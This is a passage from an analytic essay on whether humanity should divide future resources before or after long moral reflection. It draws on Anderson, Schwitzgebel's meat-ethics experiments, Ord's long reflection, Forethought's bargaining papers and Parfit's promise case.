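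She has argued elsewhere that appeals to the Golden Rule and to imagining oneself in another's place achieved little against slavery, because each side applied them using the assumptions it already held. A slaveholder could say that if he were the kind of person who needed a master, he would want one. This is a problem for Hare's method even when the person using it isn't a fanatic. Hare could reply that the slaveholder had failed to imagine the slave's life accurately, but slaves who ran away did more to correct that mistake than the slaveholder's imagination did.

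Contention can also show people what an alternative would be like. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as "experiments in living", in which freed people's disputes over the terms of their work shaped what others understood by freedom. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) suggests judging moral change by the process behind it. If people changed their norms by reducing bias or by trying something out, they have some reason to call the result progress, without first assuming that their present views are correct.

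If she is right, idealized reflection could leave out the most useful part, which is facing people who resist. A simulated slaveholder who thought alone for a thousand years would never meet anyone who refused to obey him. CEV does better in principle, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model people growing up and arguing together. But the AI would have to predict how the weak would resist, and the powerful have usually been bad at predicting that.

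A weakness of Anderson's case is that it relies heavily on the history of slavery, and other moral changes happened differently. Animals can't organize or petition, yet people in many countries have passed laws against cruelty to them. Those laws don't go far, though. Forethought observes that people slaughter around 200 million chickens a day, and that future designers could create digital minds that never complain about servitude.

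People can also use contention for intolerant ends. Suppose hundreds of thousands of believers march against a heretical temple. By Anderson's reasoning, the march is evidence that many people can't accept a rule that allows the temple. She could answer that the worshippers would have to live under a ban, whereas the marchers only have to live in the same world as the temple. But an exclusivist thinks living in the same world as the temple is a real burden, and protest alone can't settle whether he is right.

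### Long-run trends in values

Surveys show a broader shift in values that no single movement explains. Forethought summarizes the World Values Survey's finding that as countries industrialize, people tend to move from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values, giving less weight to religion and authority. As economies come to depend more on knowledge than on manufacturing, people tend to move from "survival" to "self-expression" values, giving less weight to security and more to personal freedom. Most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

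Moorhouse and MacAskill, who wrote the essay, doubt that this predicts moral convergence. Modern people are bound to find that history has moved towards modern values, so their approval of the trend is weak evidence that it leads anywhere good. They also give three explanations of the trend, none of which implies that it will continue:

- It may be one historical wave that could have gone another way. If China had industrialized first, or Germany had won the Second World War, the dominant values today might be less individualistic or more authoritarian.
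- Liberal values may suit economies that depend on educated workers. If AI makes human labour worthless, that advantage could disappear.
- Countries may have conformed to make trade easier and war less likely.

They add that progress looks less steady from some moral standpoints. A utilitarian who wants more happy lives might regret the shift to smaller families. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it contributed to the deaths of over 70 billion land animals a year.

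If liberal values do depend on the need for educated workers, AI could also threaten tolerance. A government loses something when it persecutes citizens whose work it depends on, but it would lose much less if machines could do that work. But if people become more tolerant because they feel secure, and AI makes them richer and safer, tolerance could spread further. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities, because people in every country it covers have still had to work for a living.

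### What an ethics class can change

Researchers can't test whether abolition would have happened without the pamphlets, but they can vary the arguments students read and see whether their behavior changes. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page philosophical argument against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with a link to an optional film. The other did the same with an argument for giving to charity. Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class on meat would not detectably change what students ate, while his co-authors expected it would.

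Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most small snacks.

In the first experiment, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some students had watched the film. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, dealt with both problems by using mostly non-vegetarian assistants and showing the film in only half the classes. They had receipts from 113 students who took the class and 226 who didn't.

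| Purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, studied meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| First experiment, studied charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Second experiment, studied meat | 50.7% | 41.8% |
| Second experiment, did not take the class | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In the second experiment, opinions changed about as much without the film as with it. Among students who hadn't seen it, meat fell from 30% to 25% of all purchases, which was barely statistically significant. The fall in larger purchases could have been due to chance. So reading and discussion probably changed what people ate, though the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The assistants' manner or classmates' reactions may also have contributed.

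Many students bought slightly less meat, but few, if any, became strict vegetarians. In the first experiment, students' opinions about meat only weakly predicted what they bought (a correlation of −0.13), so it isn't clear that they ate less because they had become convinced. The effect lasted at least several weeks. Jalil and colleagues ran a similar experiment with economics students, using information about climate change and health. At first the effect seemed to fade within a year, but in a later analysis covering three years, the reduction was 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal.

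Other attempts have failed. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found that a 20-minute documentary greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate. In the first Riverside experiment, vouchers for a campus restaurant also showed no effect, although only a third of the students used them. The charity lesson may have backfired, since students who had read that spending on luxuries is wrong were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid it.

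These experiments are good evidence that moral argument sometimes changes conduct. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because students' opinions about it were unsettled, and buying a different lunch is a small sacrifice. The argument also led students to object to more of what other people do. Someone who comes to see eating meat as a grave wrong may want everyone to give it up, so a class that changes students' values can also make a settlement harder to reach.

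### Educated people who adopted totalizing creeds

If long reflection made people reliably better, moral philosophers should behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust compared professional ethicists with other professors on many measures, from answering students' emails to giving to charity, and found no difference. They also found no difference in how often the two groups joined the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. Professors had careers to protect, so some who joined were probably conforming without much conviction.

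Intelligence and education did not keep people out of the leadership of such movements. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. Khieu Samphan, who became head of state under the Khmer Rouge, had a doctorate in economics from Paris. These examples can't show that reflection makes people more extreme, because many equally educated people rejected the same ideologies, and governments of all ideologies tend to recruit educated officials. The comparison of ethicists with their colleagues is better evidence, and it suggests that years of thinking about morality professionally made little difference either way.

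Most of these people also fell far short of idealized reflection. They believed falsehoods about Jews or about how peasants would respond to collective farming, and they worked in movements that punished doubt.

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács is harder to explain in this way. In a 1918 essay on Bolshevism as a moral problem, he objected that Bolshevism relied on a faith he could not share, that good can come from evil and freedom from tyranny. Within weeks he had joined the Communist Party, and he soon published a defence of the kind of moral sacrifice he had just criticized. He therefore knew the main moral objection to communism before he adopted it, and had stated it as well as most of its opponents. He remained a communist until his death in 1971, long after he had learned about Stalin's crimes. Late in life, when changing his mind would have meant admitting that he had defended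 a mistake for fifty years, he said that even the worst socialism was better than the best capitalism.

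## Should a settlement wait until after reflection?

Anyone planning a share-based settlement has to choose when to make it without knowing whether reflection will more often change people's views or leave them as they were. Lukács had fifty years to reconsider communism and stayed a communist, while the Catholic bishops changed their Church's teaching on religious freedom after two years of debate. If people divide the future now, they will do so according to views they might later give up, but if they reflect first, some of them may become less willing to share.

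### The long reflection and viatopia

Toby Ord set out the long reflection in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, an EA Forum post that collects quotations from the book, gives his three phases for humanity:

1. Reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or some other permanent disaster is low and stays low.
2. Reflect on what to aim for.
3. Achieve humanity's potential, for instance by settling other star systems.

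A division of the universe would come at the end of the second phase, and estimates of the wait vary enormously. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and William MacAskill once suggested a million. In 2026 Ord wrote that thousands of years would be ideal. He has calculated that humanity could wait millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of what it might have had.

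Ord would have people keep arguing through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, as they have for three thousand years, rather than follow a formal procedure. He thinks this messy process has already produced great moral progress. He also meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, so people would have narrower tools but not the superintelligent advisers that Forethought imagines.

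MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, viatopia, which is any state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A long reflection would be one version. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests getting there in small steps. The country leading in AI might pause development for a month and use that time to decide whether it needs another month. Or it might invite every country to a convention that would have a month to write a constitution for the world after advanced AI, including who gets which resources in space. If a month was too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

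The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objects that ordinary small choices add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, he argues, people would need a world government far more intrusive than one that merely prevented nuclear war. He adds that people would get used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the reflection might never end.

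Ord calls this a straw man because he would hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy. That answers the charge that he would freeze society, but somebody would still have to stop every government and company from taking those steps for thousands of years. *Long reflection*, an EA Forum reference entry, adds that people often can't reduce the risk of disaster without closing off some options, so the first two phases may be harder to separate than Ord's scheme suggests.

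In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) doubts that lack of time is the main problem. Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy and don't realize it, care a lot about status, and are easy to manipulate, so a longer period of thought could go wrong in the same ways as a short one. Ord largely agreed in the comments and said fixing such flaws would be part of the long reflection. But Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has mostly fixed them, whereas Ord wants security first.

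### Three orders of events

The utilitarians and the believers who abhor other people's worship could proceed in three ways. They could reflect first and then divide resources, which means leaving distant resources alone in the meantime. (*How to make the future better* recommends delaying space settlement and restricting early grabs for resources, to keep options open.) They could divide everything now and then reflect, each within their own territory. Or they could guarantee everyone a minimum share now and leave the rest undivided until they have reflected.

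An illustrative example shows what the choice depends on. Score each outcome as a fraction of the attainable value, as judged by someone who wants both sides to do well. Settling now secures 0.8. Waiting secures 1.0 if views soften, because the sides can then agree on something better, but only 0.4 if they harden. If q is the chance that views soften, waiting is worth

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6q

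This is more than 0.8 only if q is above two-thirds. If guaranteed minimum shares raise the bad outcome to 0.6, waiting is worth 0.6 + 0.4q, which is more than 0.8 when q is above one half.

Some realistic complications raise the thresholds. People who divided the universe early could still trade if their views later softened, which might raise the value of an early settlement from 0.8 to 0.95. Someone might also seize everything during the wait, which the table counts as worth nothing. This assumes that an early settlement would have prevented the seizure.

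| | Waiting without guarantees pays if the chance of softening is above | Waiting with guaranteed minimum shares pays if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 67% | 50% |
| Softer views also improve an early settlement, to 0.95 | 89% | 80% |
| 10% chance that someone seizes everything during the wait | 81% | 72% |

If the chance of a seizure were above 20%, waiting wouldn't pay even if views were certain to soften.

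Nobody has a good estimate of q for committed believers, and the two sides would disagree about what counts as a good result. As with CEV, both might agree to wait only because each expects reflection to favour its own side.

Minimum shares can be small. If each of a hundred value systems received 0.1% of the reachable universe, 90% would remain unallocated. Forethought points out that a small fraction of all resources could take many easily satisfied views close to the best future they can imagine. But a maximizer would gain very little from 0.1%, and an exclusivist would have to accept, before any reflection, that his neighbours may keep a temple forever. He might refuse for that reason, and then the guarantee would not improve the bad outcome.

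### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good bargains are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. A homeowner can insure against lightning before it strikes but not after. The paper's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Without a deal, one country would get 10,000 units of resources and the other would get 1, with even odds on which gets more. Each cares about the order of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 10,000. Each would therefore be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble. Once a deal guarantees both countries that much, about 9,800 units are left to divide however they like.

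The surplus shrinks as it becomes clearer who would win.

| Chance that the stronger side would win everything | Surplus from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

On average, the surplus shrinks with time, because it falls faster when the odds move apart than it rises when they come together. This is true even if the odds start out uneven and could move back towards even. The weaker side has more to lose by waiting, and can offer the stronger side a little extra to sign now. An even split is acceptable to both as long as neither side's chance of winning is above about 92%.

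This is a good argument for settling early between parties who value extra resources less as they get richer. It hardly works for two parties who are linear in resources, because each values the gamble at about 5,000 units and the deal would save them only the resources a fight would use up. If reflection makes people more linear, as Forethought thinks it might, people who wait lose the gain from avoiding the gamble, even if nobody's chance of winning changes.

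Wealth has a similar effect. Nadia, who kept her first ten galaxies and gave the rest to her cause, gains about 2.3 units of satisfaction by going from one galaxy to ten. After that, each further galaxy adds 0.1, so she needs 23 more to gain another 2.3. Her neighbours could win her agreement with nine galaxies when she had one, but would need 23 once she had ten. Forethought points out more generally that a bargain struck now could give many people most of what they want with fairly few resources.

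People can also trade on their uncertainty about what they will come to believe. In Forethought's example, Ava and Ben each hold 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is right, in which case she would value each unit a hundred times as much. Ben values each unit the same either way. He agrees to give her all his units if the theory is right, in return for 6 of hers if it is wrong. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, while the expected value of Ava's nearly doubles, from 545 to about 1,040. To settle the trade, they could ask a mutually trusted AI to rule on the theory at an agreed date, using a question they had worded together.

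A fanatic who is certain of his creed ought to find such trades attractive, because he can give up his whole share of every future in which the creed turns out to be false and think he has lost nothing. But he would have to accept a judge who might rule against him, and he may see any such ruling as proof that the judge is corrupt. If the ruling convinced him instead, he would lose both his faith and his share.

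Early deals also need enforcement, and a reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken agreements they made when they were weaker. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step and monitor each other, so that no single breach would be decisive. They could also build AI systems programmed to retaliate against a breach, or jointly create a force to police the deal. Forethought is more hopeful than not, but admits that leaders may find these methods too strange to trust. An earlier deal would also leave less time to test them beforehand.

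### What early terms could lock in

If Europeans had divided the world permanently in 1700, they would have counted slaves as part of their owners' shares. People today may be making equally serious mistakes. A commenter on Dai's post suggested tying the future to humanity's values in 2026, then noted that earlier civilizations would by the same logic have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

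Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, from the same series as *Convergence and Compromise*, gives MacAskill's estimate that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. In other words, he expects much of the uncertainty about how good the future will be to be settled within our lifetimes or our children's. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers, so it is worth waiting for better ones before making choices of cosmic importance.

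People may also sell their shares too cheaply. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for part of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Nadia might treat her nine galaxies the same way. This mistake would be hard to repair if AI did most of the work, because people couldn't earn back what they had lost.

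Forethought would therefore limit early deals. A rule might stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim, or require them to show that they understand the deal. Courts or AI judges might cancel deals that were clearly foolish when they were made. Deals might also settle only who owns what, leaving open what owners may do with it. These limits would also block some good deals. A test of understanding is especially problematic when one party is a fanatic, because whoever writes the test could use it to exclude the fanatic's whole sect.

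Temporary terms are another way to limit the damage. *How to make the future better* recommends that major new institutions expire unless people reauthorize them. It gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project to build the first global satellite network, which began under interim agreements. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after thirty years, partly because they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

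A settlement with a fixed end date gives each side a reason to arm for the next round of bargaining, because a side that has become stronger by then can demand more. MacAskill also warns that a government secure for ten years might use them to become secure for twenty, then forty, until nobody could remove it. A commenter pointed out that his own series of temporary constitutions could lead to the same result. The minimum shares would therefore have to be permanent, even if everything else was temporary.

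### How threats can erase the gains

Bargaining lets people trade, but it also lets them extort each other. Forethought describes a case in which Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

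Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the benefits of trade. The lovers of bliss and the lovers of wisdom each get 50% of the attainable value by keeping to themselves and 80% by building a joint society. Suppose that 5% of all resources go into carrying out threats, and that each unit spent this way does ten times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. The remaining 95% of resources produces 0.95 × 80% = 76% of the attainable value for each group, and the threats subtract 50 percentage points. Each group ends up with 26%, which is less than the 50% it would get with no trade and no threats. With these numbers, the gains from trade disappear once threats take up about 3% of resources.

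A threat works only if the victim believes it, so people might carry out threats even when doing so benefits nobody. Alice could program an AI to carry out her threat automatically if Bob refused, and Bob might refuse anyway, perhaps because he had programmed his own AI never to give in. So the technology that could enforce a peace agreement could also enforce extortion. Kind people are at a particular disadvantage, since they care about more things that others could harm and are less willing to make threats themselves.

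Until the universe is divided, everyone has an incentive to threaten the others for a better position. An early settlement would reduce that incentive only if it included an enforceable ban on threats, and Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept such a ban or that it would last. A settlement without one could even make things worse by giving a hostile group secure territory in which to prepare its threats. The charter against extreme suffering that Althaus and co-authors want would help, because it would remove the most frightening threat an extortionist could make.

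### Whether fanatics should take part

The obvious rule for who takes part in a long reflection is to give every living person an equal voice. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* sets out the case for this rule. The rule is fair, and including a wide range of views makes people more likely to find the moral truth, if there is one, or at least principles that hold up from many points of view. Even if only a few people reach the best view, they may be able to trade with the rest.

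Althaus and co-authors doubt that these arguments apply to fanatics, who want to end the inquiry and eliminate dissent. Fanatics may also treat any trade as a betrayal, and so prevent bargains that everyone else wants. If Althaus and co-authors are right that fanatics make up 6–12% of people, this group could block any decision that needed 95% support, including a decision to end the reflection, but not one that needed only two-thirds.

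Even if each person has an equal vote, the balance between groups might also shift over time. Religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than other people. If a sect started with 10% of the population and grew by 1% a year while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, it would make up half the population after about 220 years. Many of the children might leave the faith, but a reflection lasting thousands of years would still give every creed a reason to raise as many voters as it could. Fixing each group's votes at the start would remove this incentive, but later generations would have no say in how many votes their group gets.

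Excluding fanatics from a settlement is also dangerous. In the model of sharing and fighting, a group that gets nothing does better by going to war if it has any chance of winning. Althaus and co-authors, who are very worried about fanatics, say that trying to disempower them at all costs would risk conflict. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a fanatic, and they could judge wrongly, as nineteenth-century writers did when they called abolitionists fanatics.

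Fanatics could have a seat in the discussion, a veto or a share without having all three. Althaus and co-authors suggest including many voices, limiting which outcomes are permissible, and deciding smaller questions one at a time. Fanatics might then speak and vote but have no veto, and nobody could vote away anyone's minimum share. These limits would protect fanatics as well as their neighbours, since a majority could otherwise ban practices that only a minority values. Fanatics would also have something to lose by fighting, though a strong group, or one that hated its neighbours intensely, would want far more than 0.1%.

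A group could still use the delay to seize power. Most fanatical movements that have ruled a country took power by coup or revolution, as Lenin, Mao and the Iranian revolutionaries did. Hitler came to power by more conventional means after a failed coup. Authoritarian states also tend to spend more of their income on their armies than democracies do, so the peaceful side might fall behind during a long wait. AI could make a coup possible with fewer supporters and less bloodshed.

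Small risks add up over such long periods. If the chance that someone seized power was 0.1% a year, the chance over a thousand years would be 63%. Keeping the total below 20%, the point at which waiting could never be worthwhile in the earlier example, would require a yearly risk below about 0.02%. Ord argues that humanity should reach existential security before it starts to reflect at length. But a world secure enough to rule out coups for a thousand years would need strong institutions, and whoever controlled them would be best placed to seize power.

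### Whether a promise binds the person who comes out of reflection

Suppose the follower of the exclusivist creed signs an agreement to leave his neighbours' temples alone, reflects for a century, and ends up more certain than ever that false worship is an intolerable evil. He may then say that he was ignorant when he signed.

Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, because he considers his ideals essential to who he is. In middle age he loses the ideals and asks her to revoke the document. She may reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

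Unlike the wife, who made her promise to the young man, the follower made his to neighbours who are still there and can hold him to it. The neighbours may have given up a chance to defeat him when he was weak. If they kept their side of the bargain, he can't fairly cancel his just because he has changed, any more than a borrower can refuse to repay a loan for that reason.

The follower's best reply is that nobody can bind himself to do wrong. Someone who promises to help with a murder and then comes to his senses should break the promise. The follower now thinks letting the temples stand is wrong in the same way. But his neighbours could use the same argument against him. If they concluded after reflection that his way of bringing up children was cruel, they would feel just as entitled to invade. If both sides may break the agreement whenever they come to think keeping it is wrong, it protects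 neither of them when they most need it.

Forethought usefully distinguishes deals that were mistaken when people made them from deals that people merely regret afterwards. Courts release people from some contracts made under duress or by mistake. If negotiators had lied to the follower about how strong his neighbours were, he would have a good case for release. A change of belief wouldn't give him as good a case if the parties made the agreement because none of them knew what they would come to believe, since each accepted the risk of changing, much as an insurer accepts the risk of a fire.

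The parties could still allow for honest mistakes. They could release each other by mutual consent, or agree in advance that a future AI may cancel terms that were plainly unwise from the start. The follower might insist on an AI that shared his creed, so they would have to agree on which AI to use before anyone reflected. They would also need a rule for people who never signed. If the reflection lasts for thousands of years, most of those living under the agreement may have been born after it, and their ancestors' promise can't bind them. They might still have a duty to respect a fair arrangement that protects them too, but they would have to accept that reason for tolerance themselves.

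Promises are least reliable from the people they are most meant to restrain, because someone who thinks his neighbours are evil may not believe he owes them honesty. A party can also break a promise without any period of reflection, as Nazi Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union two years after the two countries signed a non-aggression pact in 1939.
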